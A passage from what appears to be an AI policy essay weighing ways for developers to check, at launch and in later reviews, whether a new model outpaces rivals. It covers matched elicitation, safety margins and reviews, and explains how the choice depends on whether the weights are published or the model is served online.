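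Matched elicitation detects a lead that comes from tools the developer already has, which is the lead it is most responsible for. The work grows with every rival that testers include, although a developer can avoid much of it by concentrating on its own model, as OpenAI did. A developer could cheat by doing the elicitation badly, but this would be harder if outside testers chose the methods, kept records of failed attempts and received the developer's own scaffold. Even honest testers will miss a lead that depends on a scaffold nobody has invented yet.

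Adding a margin protects against some of those later inventions, but it also stops releases that would have done no harm. The previous section estimated the necessary margin at about 5 points if the models share most gains and 14 points if their gains are unrelated. Near a score of 60%, and at the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, 5 points corresponds to roughly one to two months of progress and 14 points to roughly two to six months. The ranges are wide because a point represents more months of progress on some benchmarks than on others.

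A company could lose many customers by launching a few months behind. The size of the margin also depends on assumptions that the company can adjust in its own favour, so it should fix the margin before it sees the scores. The rule also can't work in the same way for everyone, because if every developer had to launch behind the best rival, nobody could release a new best model and the frontier would stop moving. Some people would welcome such a general pause, but one company's promise can't bring it about.

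A review gives the most accurate answer because testers can use methods that outsiders have discovered since the launch. It costs at least as much as matched elicitation, and testers need continued access to the old rival models, which companies may have withdrawn. A developer could choose a convenient date or leave out an awkward rival, so it should name the date, the rivals, the budget and the testers in advance. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch leaderboards, research papers and social media, and re-test deployed models whenever a promising new technique appears. This would find a lead sooner than a review on a fixed date, but a company that wanted to hide a lead could decide that no technique was promising enough.

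### What can still be done after a mistake

The value of a review depends on whether anyone can act on it. If A runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can respond to an unexpected lead within days. It can reduce the inference budget, turn off a tool, restrict the model to trusted customers or withdraw it. These steps end most further misuse through the service, but they can't undo a race that competitors have already joined or what people have already done with the model.

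If the developer has published A's weights, it can do almost nothing. People keep their copies, and anyone can combine them with any scaffold or fine-tuning method that appears later. After a review, the developer could warn others to prepare, but it couldn't take the capability back. Wallace and colleagues put more weight on what the model they assessed would add to existing ones than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because no meaningful intervention is possible after publication.

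One advantage of downloadable weights is that outside researchers can fine-tune and examine the model freely, so they may discover hidden abilities sooner than through a paid service. But attackers get the same access and don't have to publish what they find.

The right standard therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it makes sense to require thorough elicitation and a margin first, even though this will sometimes delay a harmless model. If the model will be served online, matched elicitation at launch and an early review afterward are a reasonable compromise, provided the developer has decided beforehand what it will restrict if the model proves to be ahead. The review should come within weeks if the concern is racing. Six months is soon enough only for harms that the developer can still stop by then.
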